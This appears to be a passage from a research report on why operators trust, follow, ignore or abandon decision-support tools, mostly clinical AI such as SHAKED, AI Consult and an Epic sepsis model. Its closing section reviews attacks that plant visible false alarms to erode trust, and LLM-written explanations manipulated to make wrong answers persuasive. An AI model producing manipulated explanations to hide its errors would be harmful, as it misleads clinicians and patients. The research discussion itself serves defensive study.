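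Developers have to reduce false alarms to make alerts about rare events more credible. On the general ward, raising sensitivity from 90 to 100 per cent would increase the share of alerts that are true only from 8 to 9 per cent, whereas raising specificity to 99 per cent would increase it to 48 per cent.

The nurse can also check the patient before deciding whether to respond. If a check takes five minutes, she spends an hour checking 12 alerts to find each true one, which is probably worth it if she has the hour. Ignoring every alert is therefore correct only if responding is very burdensome and she has no quick way to check. Even after checking, she will dismiss most alerts, because a perfect operator would dismiss 990 of the 1,080, or 92 per cent.

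### How often clinicians override alerts

Prescribing software warns clinicians of allergies, unsuitable doses and harmful drug interactions, and they override most of these warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts and found a combined override rate of 79.8 per cent. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) found that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95 per cent of some 4.4 million alerts of all kinds. Inpatient staff there saw more than three alerts for every drug they ordered.

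High override rates do not show that clinicians are making mistakes, since a clinician who responded correctly to every alert could have one too. Reviewers have to judge whether each override was justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies, many of which did this by comparing overrides with guidelines and patients' records. Depending on the study, 63 to 100 per cent of allergy alert overrides were judged appropriate, compared with 0 to 95 per cent for drug interaction alerts. Each study used its own criteria, which may explain some of the variation, but the results vary too widely to support a general conclusion about clinicians' judgment.

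Clinicians respond to some alerts more than others. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes hospital software that graded its alerts and stopped the prescription in 97 per cent of cases at the mandatory level, 54 per cent at the warning level and 1 per cent at the reminder level. The mandatory level may have left prescribers little choice, but the gap between warnings and reminders suggests that they responded to the grading.

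Responses also vary with the setting. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a narrower kind of alert, which warns that a patient's genes affect how the body handles certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63 per cent of these alerts. They overrode 4 per cent in emergency care and 52 per cent in family and internal medicine.

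Hospitals often blame overrides on alert fatigue, in which too many irrelevant alerts lead clinicians to ignore even the important ones. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, which a single override rate cannot show.

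*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared two possible causes of alert fatigue, mental overload and desensitisation from seeing the same alert repeatedly. Primary care clinicians overrode more alerts when several appeared for one patient. According to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, neither their overall workload nor repeated exposure to the same alert was related to overrides. These findings fit overload at the moment of decision better than a gradual cry-wolf effect.

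Baysari's team tested whether drug interaction alerts help patients. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* compares two Australian hospitals that introduced electronic records with the alerts and three that introduced them without. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patients' charts from before and after the change. Baysari told Australian Pharmacist that the alerts reduced neither clinically relevant interactions nor harm.

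The pharmacists found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200, or 0.5 per cent, harmed the patient. Software that warned of every one would have given 185 false alerts for each true one. The true risk may be higher than 0.5 per cent, because clinicians had presumably been monitoring many of these patients or adjusting their doses. An alert that prompts such precautions is useful even if no harm follows.

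Overriding most alerts is also risky if it becomes automatic. Baysari suspects that clinicians dismiss alerts out of habit, without reading them. A doctor who reads 12 alerts and dismisses the 11 false ones has used the tool well. If she dismisses all 12 unread, she misses the one valid alert, even though her override rate is only slightly higher.

### When is disuse an error?

The argument that an operator is wrong to ignore a tool has four premises:

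1. The tool makes better decisions on average than she does.
2. She cannot tell which of its answers are wrong.
3. Consulting the tool and checking its answers costs her little.
4. She wants the same outcome as its designers.

If all four premises are true, ignoring the tool makes her decisions worse and gains her nothing. The forecasting experiments on algorithm aversion come close to meeting all four, which is why their participants' choices look like mistakes, but at work any of the premises can be false.

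A tool that helps on average may still make a particular operator less accurate. Earlier studies of the mammogram software had concluded that it either helped on average or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on other cases. Readers whom it made worse would have been right to switch it off, but they could hardly have known this without feedback on the correct answers.

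An operator who can recognise the tool's errors should overrule it selectively. A common reason for overriding a drug interaction alert is that the patient has already taken the two drugs together without trouble, which the software may not take into account. Suppose a tool is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a doctor alone in 80. If she corrects 10 of the tool's 15 errors, she gets 95 right. But if she also overrules 20 of its correct answers, she gets only 75 right, fewer than she would have alone. Her disuse is then an error, caused by overestimating how well she can spot the tool's mistakes.

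The time it takes to use a tool can outweigh the benefit. Suppose a tool raises a clinician's correct decisions from 80 to 85 in 100 cases, and consulting it and checking its answer takes three minutes a case. She spends 300 minutes to get five more decisions right, or an hour for each. That hour is worthwhile if the decision concerns cancer, but not if it concerns two similar painkillers and other patients are waiting.

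Designers and operators may weigh false alarms and missed events differently. A supplier who fears a lawsuit over a missing warning, but not over an unnecessary one, has a reason to warn about everything. In a report to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, Malone (2023) names the perceived risk of liability as one obstacle to more useful drug interaction alerts, along with customers' competing needs and old systems that are hard to adapt. If 11 alerts in 12 are false, a supplier who thinks a missed interaction is 50 times as bad as a false alert can reasonably issue them all, while a doctor who thinks it is only 5 times as bad can reasonably ignore them all.

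Ignoring a tool can be rational for a doctor and still be bad for the patient. She may be saving time for sicker patients, or she may want to go home early, and whether she is right depends partly on her reason.

### Automation bias

People also follow tools when they should not. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, whose work Alberdi and colleagues describe, found two kinds of error among students monitoring a simulated flight. In errors of commission, the students followed wrong advice despite better evidence against it, and in errors of omission, they failed to act because the tool did not warn them. The students knew the automated aid could be wrong and the other instruments were always right, but many still followed the aid when the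 instruments contradicted it.

Experts are vulnerable too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
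|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare good advice with bad, so the gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) summarises another study that measured the harm separately. Wrong AI advice lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 223 health professionals to significantly below their unaided level. The review also reports that people defer to a tool more as its answers become harder to check. A tool whose answers are hard to check can therefore lead some operators to ignore it and others to follow it blindly.

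Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o if they wished, and about 70 per cent did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version had none.

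Results from written cases may not carry over to real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the groups did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers take this as strong evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's output. However, the trial did not compare good advice with bad, so it does not show that physicians would have caught serious errors.

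Errors of omission can also result from reasonable behaviour. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a mammogram reader who knows that the software finds most cancers may stop recalling borderline cases it has not marked, since a clinic cannot re-examine everyone. She may then miss cancers she would have caught without the software, even if she misses fewer overall.

The same can happen on the hospital ward. Suppose a nurse working alone would catch 70 of the 100 deteriorations, including 7 of the 10 that the software misses. If she answers every alert and stops watching patients who have none, she catches 90. The net gain of 20 consists of 27 patients who are better off and 7 who are worse off. Alberdi and colleagues warn that a tool could transfer risk in this way to patients of a particular age or ethnic group.

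If a miss then prompts the nurse to start watching the patients without alarms again, she is relying less on the absence of an alarm and may catch those seven as well. She would have to watch 8,920 patients to do so, or about 1,270 for each one she catches. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the watching takes and what else she could do with the time.

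## Why deployed tools stay in use or are abandoned

A nurse who dismisses one alert may answer the next, so a single decision is weak evidence of whether she will still be using the software in six months. Continued use also depends on other people's decisions. Adoption comes first, when an organisation buys a tool and its operators try it. Some operators then settle into a workaround, in which they leave the tool switched on but work without it, for instance by closing every alert unread. An organisation can also withdraw a tool, whatever its operators think of it.

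Usage figures that count new and continuing users together can rise even when many people abandon a tool. Suppose 20 more doctors at a hospital try a tool each month, and half of them give it up after their first month. The tool has 20 users in the first month, 30 in the second and 40 in the third.

### Two theories of continued use

The technology acceptance model is the best-known account of why people take up software. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) traced use to two beliefs: that a system will improve one's work (perceived usefulness) and that using it will take little effort (perceived ease of use). As in Lee and See's account of trust, beliefs shape people's intention to use a system, and that intention leads to use. Ease of use also adds to usefulness, because less time spent operating a tool leaves more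 time for the work itself.

The model predicts that a failure will reduce use only if it changes one of the two beliefs. Under the model, a nurse who sees a wrong risk score but still thinks the scores help her overall would keep using them as before. The model also predicts that use can fall without any error, for example if a new login screen makes the tool slower to open.

Bhattacherjee (2001), in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, argued that continuing to use a system differs from adopting it because users can now compare the system with what they expected. He borrowed the idea from research on why customers buy a product again. When experience matches or exceeds expectations, which he called confirmation, users are more satisfied and find the system more useful. Satisfaction and perceived usefulness determine whether they intend to keep using it. He tested the model in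 a survey of online banking customers and found that satisfaction predicted their intention more strongly than perceived usefulness did.

The technology acceptance model and Bhattacherjee's model disagree about what happens when a tool's performance hasn't changed but is worse than promised. Suppose two wards receive the same software for predicting patient deterioration, and one in 12 of its alerts is true. The trainer on one ward tells the nurses this, while the supplier's representative on the other tells them that most alerts will be true. If the nurses on both wards find the software equally useful after a month, the technology acceptance model predicts equal use. Bhattacherjee's model predicts that more nurses on the second ward will stop using it because they are disappointed.

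Neither theory fits compulsory use, such as the night nurse's. Both also explain intentions, usually measured by questionnaire, which people do not always carry out. Neither original model includes trust as a separate cause, which limits how well they explain abandonment. A nurse's loss of trust appears as lower usefulness or disappointment, and so does a dashboard that takes too long to open.

### Accurate tools that changed little

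An accurate tool may not affect people's decisions, even when they look at its output. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports a randomised trial of RISKINDEX, software that uses age, sex and routine blood tests to estimate an emergency patient's risk of dying within 31 days. According to the trial's protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, the software had already achieved an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.98 in three other hospitals.

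The RISKINDEX trial included 1,303 patients in a single Dutch emergency department. Doctors saw the score for 644 of them, chosen at random. The score reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' own judgments, depending on whether the researchers asked the doctors how worried they were, how ill the patient seemed or whether the patient's death would surprise them. Yet doctors changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each.

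The score often gave the doctors new information, since it was higher or lower than they had expected in about half the cases. But they saw it only after they had examined the patient and drawn up a preliminary plan, when it had less chance to influence their decisions. A patient's risk of death also does not show which treatment would reduce it, so a doctor could believe the score completely and still have no reason to do anything differently. Some of the doctors rated the score's added value and gave it low ratings, which is evidence about perceived usefulness more than about trust.

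The main figure may slightly understate the effect. The doctors said whether they wanted to change the treatment plan, so the count might leave out a doctor who only checked on a patient more often. Still, a usage log would have recorded that doctors viewed the score for many patients, although almost no doctors acted on it.

*From prediction to practice* (Raven, de Hond and colleagues, 2026) describes an accurate tool that failed to become part of the routine at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Every five minutes, the software estimated each emergency patient's probability of needing hospital admission. It continued to perform well and stayed well calibrated while in use. After four months, 25 staff answered a questionnaire. About half said they rarely used the tool, and 17 per cent said they never did. Fewer than before agreed that a real-time dashboard could support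 their daily work.

The reasons were practical. Staff had to open the dashboard separately from the patient records at the start of each shift. Nurses could see that a patient would probably need a bed, but they had no authority to admit anyone. Doctors could admit patients, but they often waited for test results or a specialist's agreement. If the ward was full, no bed was available even when the prediction was early and correct. Perceived usefulness seemed to fall more among nurses, who could do least with the information.

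This looks more like the disappointment in Bhattacherjee's model than a loss of trust, because the predictions remained good but the hoped-for benefit did not appear. Staff were also less worried after the trial period that AI would replace them, which would be unlikely if they had turned against the software entirely. The size of these changes is uncertain because there were only 25 respondents.

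The clearest evidence of a decline in use comes from SHAKED, a program that used several language models to advise doctors in another emergency department. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, a pilot study in *Nature Medicine*, followed it for four weeks. Yesil (2026) reports the main results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. The study included 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled answers clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68 to 30 per cent. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

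With each additional hour on shift, the odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28 per cent. At that rate, a doctor with a 68 per cent chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 36 per cent chance after four hours and a 13 per cent chance after eight. Yesil concludes that fatigue made doctors less likely to use the tool.

Fatigue can explain why use fell within a shift, but it does not explain well why use fell over four weeks. Doctors start each shift rested, so unless later shifts were longer or harder, tiredness alone would have produced the same average use in the fourth week as in the first. Something else probably changed. The novelty may have worn off, or the doctors may have learnt which cases the program helped with. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations. The doctors may also have trusted the program less. Experts approved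 of its answers, but that does not show what the doctors on duty thought of them.

Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 earlier studies for *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*. They also found that successful adoption was more consistently associated with links to the patient record, a good fit with the work and clinician involvement than with the algorithm's performance alone. Accuracy may still matter. Hospitals seldom install a tool that tested badly, so studies of installed tools mostly compare good ones with each other. Only 8 of the 20 reviewed studies that evaluated a tool did so live or prospectively.

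### AI Consult in Kenya

Use can also grow over time. Penda Health, a private company, runs 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has a diploma in clinical medicine but is not a doctor. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its patient records. In the first version, a clinician pressed a button to send the visit notes, without the patient's identity, to the language model GPT-4, which returned advice on diagnosis and treatment.

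Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, examined records of 258,106 visits from February to the start of October 2024. The share of visits in which clinicians used AI Consult rose from 4 to 47 per cent. Some of the 42 staff who gave their views had at first feared that the tool would replace them or doubted that it would add anything. Staff attributed their growing confidence to repeated training, help from colleagues and improvements to the tool. Clinicians complained early on that the answers were too long, so Penda offered a summary of at most one paragraph. By September, clinicians chose the summary alone in 58 per cent of the visits where they used the tool, and the long version alone in 9 per cent.

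In the other half of visits, clinicians mostly did without the tool because they felt able to manage. If a case looked familiar after the first few questions, they often saw no need for a second opinion. Some found that typing in the details took extra time, and the internet connection sometimes failed. The tool also recommended drugs that are unavailable in Kenya, departed from the national guidelines and, in one example, classified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

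Use grew despite these errors. Clinicians rated 31 per cent of the answers, and 99.5 per cent of those ratings were positive. However, only clinicians who chose to press the button gave ratings, and dissatisfied ones could have stopped pressing it instead of complaining. The logs identified the visit and the clinic but not the clinician, so they cannot show how many people tried the tool and gave up. A figure of 47 per cent could mean half the clinicians used it for nearly all their patients, or all of them used it for about half.

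Obong'o and colleagues warn that if a tool gives advice only on request, overconfident clinicians will not ask for it when they need it. That may be right, but the study did not measure what happened to patients. The log does not show whether a clinical officer who skipped the tool was saving time on a simple cold or had overconfidently mistaken pneumonia for one.

Penda responded with a second version that ran automatically as clinicians wrote their notes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested it in a trial between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

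| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23 per cent lower with AI Consult, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. The unadjusted failure rate was higher with the tool, probably because the groups were unevenly spread over the clinics. The largest clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it. The trial does not show that AI Consult prevents treatment failures, and Agweyu and colleagues think any benefit is probably modest.

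Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts more often found these clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Better care of this kind may make little difference within two weeks to patients who mostly get well anyway.

Clinicians in the trial often followed only part of the advice they had not asked for. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which the tool gives unprompted when something in the notes looks wrong or harmful, and considered 92 per cent of them entirely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 of the 1,000 cases, so they must have followed at least some of it in at least 484 of the 716.

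Because the tool ran automatically, clinicians no longer had to decide whether to open it, but they still decided how much of each answer to use. They may have used only part of the advice because they distrusted it, were short of time, had a patient who could not pay for a test or simply disagreed, and the percentages do not distinguish between these reasons.

### Older cases of failure and poor fit

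Ericsson, the Swedish telecommunications company, nearly abandoned a tool called TRR before most of its engineers could have lost trust in it. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (Borg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) describes TRR, which reads fault reports and predicts which development team should handle each one. Ericsson started turning a research prototype into a product in 2017. At first TRR only added its prediction to each report, and a coordinator chose the team.

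After about a year, TRR was right roughly 50 per cent of the time, compared with 75 to 78 per cent for the existing manual process. A line manager had said in the summer of 2018 that the project would end unless accuracy reached 70 per cent by November. The developers raised it to about 65 per cent, and the company put the project on hold.

A less ambitious plan revived TRR. One part of the organisation agreed to let it assign reports automatically, but only when its stated confidence was above a set threshold, and people would handle the rest. The manager who championed the plan said he could cope with two or three mistakes. TRR made its first automatic assignment in April 2019, and by the end of that year it covered all the modules of Ericsson's 4G and 5G systems. It assigned about 30 per cent of incoming reports on average, with 75 per cent accuracy, and engineers resolved those reports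 around 21 per cent faster. For these reports TRR was no longer strictly decision support, since it made the assignment itself.

Trust in TRR suffered because of its mistakes. When a new kind of fault appeared, several similar reports could arrive within days, and TRR would send them all to the same wrong team. One engineer recalled the reaction as "Why do we have this thing?" The radio software teams received many of these reports. Some sent angry emails, and during one period the teams asked the developers to stop TRR from assigning reports to them automatically. But Ericsson kept the tool, and by the end of 2021 several interviewees saw it as a normal part of the process. Even an engineer who had suffered from its mistakes was beginning to view it more favourably.

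Players in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game benefited when errors followed a pattern, because they could learn to override them. The radio engineers could see the pattern too, but TRR had already put the reports in their queue. They had to read each one and pass it on, while the time saved went to coordinators elsewhere. Borg and colleagues call this a misalignment of costs and benefits, where one person may refuse to regularly spend an extra half hour so that another can save several hours. People in this position can object to a tool even when they judge its accuracy correctly.

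Some coordinators did not know that TRR now assigned reports automatically, and one thought it still only made recommendations. We can infer little about their trust from their continued use, because the tool worked in the background and they were not deciding whether to consult it.

In April 2020 the committee overseeing clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis-alert tool because it had begun to give spurious alerts. The tool came from Epic, whose patient-record software many American hospitals use. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson and colleagues (2021) attribute the spurious alerts to the Covid-19 pandemic, which had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

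Wong and colleagues (2021) later tested the same model on records from the hospital's patients before the pandemic. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, reports an AUROC of 0.63 and a sensitivity of 33 per cent, so the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. The pandemic may therefore have revealed existing weaknesses in the tool more than it caused new ones, in which case this is not a simple example of brittleness ending in abandonment. Missed cases are easier to overlook than a sudden flood of false alerts. Epic has since revised the model.

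The decision to withdraw the tool was also the committee's. Nurses may well have stopped believing the alerts before then, but a committee that monitored the tool properly could have withdrawn it while the nurses still trusted it.

Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, had performed about as well as specialists in earlier tests. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) is a field study of its introduction at 11 clinics in Thailand in 2018 and 2019. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, often in rooms that were not dark enough. The software rejected 21 per cent of the 1,838 images it received in the first six months because their quality was too low. Slow internet connections delayed the results and held up the queue.

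A safe tool should reject a poor photograph rather than make a confident guess, because graceful degradation requires a warning. In these clinics, however, a patient with an unreadable photograph had to see a specialist at a hospital, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes. Some nurses worked around the tool by discouraging patients from taking part, to spare them this. More accurate predictions would not have solved this problem.

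The project continued despite these difficulties. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) reports a later study at nine sites in Thailand's national screening programme, where specialists checked the software's readings. The software found 91 per cent of the patients whose sight was at risk and correctly cleared 95 per cent of the others.

### Withdrawal by the organisation

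Hospital managers often drop a tool for reasons that have little to do with its operators' experience. *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* (Becker's Hospital Review) quotes American technology chiefs on their decisions, and *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) adds a case from Nebraska. Some of the tools handled paperwork or advised patients, so not all of them are decision support as this report uses the term, but the decisions to stop using them are comparable.

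| Organisation | Tool | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| FMOL Health | Help with billing codes | Far harder to install than promised; cancelled before launch |
| Baptist Health South Florida | Online guide to the right kind of care | Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and 90% of the time it suggested urgent or emergency care when better options existed |
| City of Hope | Commercial software for improving clinical records | Worries about security and privacy; the hospital built its own |
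| Mahaska Health | Separate AI pilots | Unproven in clinical work, or likely to duplicate Epic's plans |
| Nebraska Medicine | Cancer registry tool | Accuracy levelled off near 80% |

Nobody at FMOL Health could have lost trust in the tool by using it, because it never went live. City of Hope liked the idea enough to build a replacement. At Baptist Health, the guide gave poor advice and few people used it, but distrust may not explain the low use. Patients would seldom know that a clinic could have treated them just as well as an emergency department, and with so few users, the guide may never have been popular.

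No single level of accuracy determines whether a tool stays in use. Nebraska Medicine gave up on its tool at an accuracy slightly higher than the 75 per cent at which Ericsson's tool, TRR, became routine, although the two figures measure different things. TRR was roughly as accurate as the people it replaced, and a wrong assignment only lost a team some time. A cancer registry, however, needs correct records. If a tool gets one entry in five wrong and its operators can't tell which, they have to check every entry, and the tool may no longer save them any work.

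Redundancy became a prominent reason for abandoning tools in 2026. In November, Bruce (2026) reported in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* that hospital technology chiefs were dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic had made redundant. His examples include Baptist Health's guide and the AI cameras that watched for falls at Renown, another health system. HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026) describes the same preference for Epic. Kevin Coloton, who runs a company that manages hospital billing, told HFMA that hospitals will prefer a larger supplier's product even if it is only close to equivalent. He also blamed weak financial returns for many of the cuts.

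A hospital can abandon a tool that works. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Tech investments health systems are scrutinizing in 2026*, Muhammad Siddiqui, the technology chief of Reid Health in Indiana, said of tools under review there, "These tools did not fail, and many delivered limited wins." The cost of supporting them, connecting them to other systems and overseeing them counted against them. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI regrets?*, he said of earlier purchases that his organisation had pursued interesting ideas before it had fully defined the problem.

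Managers can also keep a tool that disappoints. John Muir Health in California had pilots with poor adoption and results below projections, but kept them because the suppliers were still improving them. An operator there may have stopped using a tool long before managers announce that they are retiring it.

All these accounts come from the executives responsible for buying or cancelling the tools. An executive may find it easier to say that Epic now offers the same function than to admit that doctors never wanted the original. The reports do not compare the executives' explanations with the operators' views, so they are good evidence of how organisations justify withdrawing a tool but weaker evidence of what caused the withdrawal.

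### How much lost trust explains

The case for lost trust as a cause of abandonment is stronger than these stated reasons suggest, because people may attribute its effects to something else. A doctor who trusts a tool less will check more of its answers, which takes time. If she then stops using it, she may sincerely tell an interviewer that she was too busy. Her manager may cancel the licence, citing low use and a poor return, and switch to Epic's version.

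Tools can go unused for reasons other than lost trust. The Leiden nurses had to open a separate screen and had no power to act on what it showed, which is enough to explain low use even if they believed every number. SHAKED offers the best quantitative evidence that workload reduces use, since use fell with each hour on shift. But the researchers did not control hours on shift, and the patients or tasks may have differed late in a shift. Workload is a well-supported reason for skipping a tool on a given evening, but it is less certain that workload leads people to abandon the tool.

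Liability seems more likely to keep a distrusted tool in use than to end its use. Scientific American describes a nurse named Hart who disputed an AI alert because his patient had damaged kidneys. The hospital's protocol made the alert an order, and his objection came across as defiance. Such rules protect a hospital against the charge that it ignored a warning, whatever its nurses think of the tool. None of the technology chiefs in the 2025 article mentioned fear of lawsuits as a reason to stop using a tool, although City of Hope's worries about privacy come close.

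Redundancy is the easiest cause of abandonment to establish when a hospital replaces one tool with another that does the same job. MUSC Health in South Carolina had planned to buy a small supplier's software for handling denied insurance claims, but chose Epic's because it was ready sooner. The hospital's staff had not used the first product, so a bad experience with it could not have reduced their trust.

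To isolate the effect of lost trust on use, one would need a deployment in which use fell after trust fell, while the workload, the rules and the alternatives stayed the same. None of these deployments fits that description. Experiments on trust control such conditions much better, but most last minutes or hours and end before anyone could abandon a tool.

The Ericsson radio teams come closest to a case where errors led to a loss of trust and then to abandonment. They complained after visible clusters of errors, described a loss of confidence, and asked the developers to stop the automatic assignments. But every misrouted report also gave them extra work, and it is unclear from the interviews whether they would have made the same request if somebody else had dealt with those reports.

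## Attacks that make operators distrust a sound tool

The errors that turned Ericsson's radio teams against TRR were accidental, but an attacker could cause visible errors on purpose to make an organisation stop using a good tool. It would hardly matter whether anyone acted on the errors.

Security engineers try to protect three properties of a system: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with the data or the output) and availability (the system works when people need it). An attack that makes a tool give wrong answers damages its integrity. If the operators then give up on the tool, they have lost something close to availability, even if the tool is still running and its answers are right again. A fall in use is easier to miss than a crashed server, which technicians usually notice within minutes.

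### What attack research counts

Much of the research on attacks against AI concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model produce wrong outputs. Researchers usually score these attacks by the wrong outputs they cause, which makes sense for a system that acts by itself. With a decision support tool, a wrong output does direct harm only if a person accepts it, and a person who rejects it may then reject correct outputs too.

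Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, counted how often research on adversarial examples considers people. In a public list of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025, 5,719 had at least one of 15 words such as "human", "trust" or "confidence" in the title or abstract. Software then compared the abstracts with descriptions of six human-related topics, and the researchers checked the matches by hand. Only nine papers, about 0.1 per cent of the list, dealt meaningfully with any of the topics. Four of the nine were classed under trust in AI, and none under the effect on people's decisions.

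The count is probably too low, because the software could have missed relevant papers whose abstracts used different wording, and the list may omit work by researchers who study users rather than security. Even if the true count were ten times as high, the share would still be below 1 per cent.

### The self-limiting argument

Fan and colleagues argue that an attack on a tool with human users tends to limit itself:

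1. The attack causes errors that users can see.
2. The errors lower users' trust.
3. Users who distrust the tool stop relying on it.
4. Once they have stopped, further attacks cannot affect their decisions.

If this is right, studies that test only the model overstate the damage an attacker can do.

*Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019) reports a flight simulator experiment that supports the argument well. It exposed 30 airline pilots to false alarms from the system that warns of nearby terrain. On the first approach to the runway, 20 of the 30 broke off the landing and climbed away. Those 20 got another false alarm on their second approach, and only one broke off again, so the attack had almost stopped working as measured by abandoned landings.

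Twelve of the 30 pilots also switched off the warning system, and none of the twelve would have trusted it later in the flight. In another scenario, the collision-avoidance system warned of aircraft that did not exist. Twenty-six pilots turned its alerts down, and 11 of them ended with it on standby, where it gives no warnings. Across the two scenarios, pilots switched off the affected system in 23 of 60 cases (38 per cent).

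Switching off the terrain alarm may well have been sensible for that approach, because the pilots were sure of their position and found the alarm distracting. It becomes dangerous if the system is still off later, when the aircraft really is too low. The pilots knew that the study was about cyber attacks, though not which ones or when, and they flew without a second crew member. A crew without that knowledge might take longer to suspect a false alarm. Still, 27 of the 30 said they would respond to the terrain alarm the same way in a real aircraft.

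### Errors that users do not see

The first step of the argument fails if users never discover the errors. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied less on a bad adviser only when they learnt the correct answers. An attacker can keep causing errors without reducing users' trust in the tool, as long as the errors go unnoticed.

Explanations can help hide an error. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied explanations manipulated to make a wrong answer convincing. Their 205 participants came from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation written by a language model. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating, which was the explanation in about 65 per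 cent of cases.

| Ratings included | Mean trust, wrong answers | Mean trust, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based mainly on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based mainly on the person's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

The main result, in the first row, is that people trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones when they judged by the explanation. The difference was not statistically significant. In biology, medicine and health, they trusted the wrong answers more.

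People were less gullible overall than the first row suggests. It leaves out those who judged an answer by what they already knew, and across all the questions trust was about 0.4 points lower for wrong answers. The comparison is also between wrong answers and right ones, so it does not show how much the manipulation added to the ordinary effect of an explanation. Kim and colleagues had already found that explanations made people more likely to agree with wrong answers even when no attacker was involved. The participants also reported their trust without having to act on it. They were not professionals in the fields concerned, and a doctor might have spotted more of the medical errors.

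The same data bear on the second step, that errors lower trust. Visible errors did so in many of the experiments described earlier, but here mean trust fell only slowly, from about 4.9 at the start to about 4.5 at the end, although three quarters of the answers were wrong. People trusted an answer about as much after a wrong answer as after a right one. When asked about AI in general before and after the study, 10.1 per cent of participants moved from "somewhat trust" to neutral, and 10.9 per cent made the opposite move. This is far from the rapid collapse of confidence that the same three researchers describe in their 2025 paper.

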